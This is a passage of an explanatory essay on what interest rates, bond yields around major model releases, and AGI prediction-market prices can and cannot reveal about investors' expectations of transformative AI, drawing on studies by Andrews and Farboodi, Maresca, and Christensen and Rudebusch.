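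The newest version of the paper dates from June 2026. According to the July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the June version still holds that faster growth and extinction risk both raise rates, but it also covers several exceptions. Uncertainty about future income may lead people to save more, which lowers rates. Rates may also stay flat if people are short-sighted, if they judge their consumption against a standard that rises with everyone else's, or if growth brings many new kinds of goods.

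*agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates* discusses the new-goods exception. If AGI leads to life-extending treatments that people would pay almost anything for, a dollar could be worth as much after AGI as before, even though everyone is richer. One commenter thought that this prevents people from reading timelines literally from interest rates, but that greater wealth would still probably make each dollar matter less. On that view, a low rate is still evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

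In two models by Caleb Maresca, who also ran the trading simulation, interest rates depend heavily on who gains from AI. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human work, and households control the AI workers in proportion to the capital they own when it arrives. Owning capital today therefore gives households a claim on the AI workers' future wages as well as the usual return. Bonds don't provide that claim, so they have to pay much more interest to attract buyers. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for wealth.

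His 2026 model gives the opposite result. The rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may lose wages and end up consuming less. In the earlier formula, m is below 1 for the shareholders and above 1 for the bondholders. The bondholders therefore save for AGI as they would for a disaster, which lowers yields.

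Interest rates can also rise for reasons that have little to do with AI timelines. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan links higher borrowing costs to AI companies' investment, which Goldman Sachs estimates at $7.6 trillion over five years. Borrowing on that scale could push up rates even if the data centres never run a transformative system. Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise the long-run real rate. They also describe the view of the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, that AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

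### What yields did when companies released new models

Many things affect the level of a yield, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how government bond yields changed around AI news. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. If faster AI progress raises interest rates, yields should have risen around impressive releases.

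Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the fall lasted for about six weeks after the release. To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same calendar years. Over a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side, changes as large as the real ones were rare, with a p-value of 0.039 after correcting for testing many bonds at once. Over the full window, the corrected p-value was 0.13, which is not significant by the usual standard.

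They also sorted the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved around each one. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. Yields didn't rise significantly around the 13, although they should have if bad news for AI simply had the opposite effect of good news. Even these 13 releases may have been good news in a broader sense. On a separate Metaculus question about human-level AI before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

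To convert the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates from TIPS for the period between 10 and 20 years ahead. These fell by about 0.098 percentage points around an average release, compared with other dates. Their model is a more careful version of the formula above, with γ set to 2, and it allows two main explanations:

- Investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points.
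- Investors lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is one after which money no longer matters, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has everything they want.

A mixture of the two would also fit. Greater uncertainty about growth would have had a larger effect on more distant years, but they found almost no sign of this.

Multiplying the second figure by 30 releases gives a fall of 2.93 percentage points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors would have had to believe in a yearly hazard of at least 2.9% when ChatGPT appeared, which is about a 45% chance of an extreme outcome over 20 years. Hardly anyone believes bond investors thought this in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi also call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

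The direction of the change is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on m. If money is worthless after the event, so that m is 0, a fall of 0.098 points in the forward rate means that the yearly hazard fell by 0.098 points. If m is 2 because bondholders expect to lose income, the same fall means that the hazard rose by the same amount. The second reading fits the Metaculus split much better, since yields fell mostly when forecasters moved their AGI forecasts earlier.

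Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations that don't require bondholders to expect losses. AI may enrich wealthy households, which save a large share of what they gain and put some of it into safe bonds. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, which would make American government debt safer and lower its yield. If so, insurance against a government default should have become cheaper, but its price moved little around the releases.

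Christensen and Rudebusch doubt that such long windows should be used. Each window spans 61 trading days, and with 16 releases in 2025 alone, the windows cover most of that year and include much unrelated economic news. Christensen and Rudebusch counted only the day before each release, the release day and the day after. Across 26 release dates to September 2025, their four estimates of the expected long-run rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. That is about 0.01 points per release, roughly a ninth of the fall in forward rates that Andrews and Farboodi found. The two studies measure different periods, but most of the larger effect seems to come from outside those three days. Some of it may still be a real response to the releases, since outsiders often test models before their release, and yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days beforehand.

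Removing the premiums also made a large difference. During the three-day windows, the 10-year TIPS yield fell by a total of nearly one percentage point, more than three times as much as the average estimate of the expected long-run rate. The rest of the fall came from changes in premiums or in the rates expected over the next few years, so an analyst who treated all of it as news about the distant future would have overstated that news more than threefold.

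Other results from the same study raise doubts about whether AI caused even the smaller fall. The estimates of the long-run rate also fell by an average of 0.23 points in the three days around the Federal Reserve's policy meetings, which few economists expect to affect real rates permanently. Yet the rates rose by more than a point overall in this decade. So they tended to rise on ordinary days and fall around two unrelated kinds of event, and nobody has explained why.

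### What a price can still show

A change in a contract's price is easier to interpret than its level. The odds in the price are m times the odds that traders believe in, so dividing the new odds by the old odds cancels m if it has stayed the same. Suppose a one-year AGI contract rises from 13% to 17% after a new benchmark result. The odds in the price have increased by a factor of 1.37, and so have the traders' own odds, whether m is 0.25 or 2. This factor is the likelihood ratio that the traders assigned to the news. An organiser can compare it with the ratio implied by a forecaster's answers. The calculation fails if m also changes, as it might if a government promised on the same day to share the gains from AI with everyone.

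If m is the same every year, prices also preserve the pattern of hazards over time. The nearly constant 13% in the OpenAI contracts would then mean that traders expect a nearly constant hazard, though perhaps at a different level. The waiting cost grows with the horizon and could hide a pattern, so this inference works best for contracts that end within a few years.

For the level, the most anyone can give is a range. Solving the formula for p gives

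p = price / (price + m × (1 − price))

If the price is 13% and m is between 0.25 and 2, p is between 7% and 37%. An organiser can narrow this range by asking traders how their own income would change if AGI arrived. Even the full range would rule out B's 2%, provided the contract was really about AGI.

Bond yields can set only a lower limit on the yearly hazard. If an analyst could show that expectations of transformative AI had added one percentage point to a forward rate, the hazard would have to be at least about 1%, because bonds keep their full value in every history in which AI hasn't arrived. But if those expectations had added nothing, the hazard could still be any size, since m might be close to 1. Investors could therefore expect transformative AI even when yields are low.

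Comparing the prices of two assets can cancel out the effect of extinction risk. Suppose an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one (TIPS) both pay out in 15 years, and neither is worth anything if everyone is dead. If they would cost 60 and 75 cents with no risk of extinction, a 10% risk lowers the prices to 54 and 67.5 cents. The ratio is 0.8 in both cases, so any change in it must come from beliefs about futures in which money still has value.

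Andrews and Farboodi used this to test whether investors had only changed their minds about extreme outcomes. Around model releases, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS at maturities of about nine years and longer, so changing fears of extinction can't be the whole explanation. The direction of the change suggests that investors also began to expect lower long-run inflation. Share prices are less useful for such tests because they depend on companies' future profits as well as on the value of money. Neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chip maker Nvidia showed a lasting unusual change around the releases.

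The same cancellation limits what we can learn from the prices of AGI contracts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives this year, including a 10% chance that it arrives and kills everyone, and that money keeps its ordinary value in all other cases. Traders survive to collect on "yes" in 10% of cases and on "no" in 80%, so the price of "yes" is 10/90, or about 11%. This is the probability that AGI arrives given that people survive to collect the money. Neither price reflects the 10% chance of extinction.
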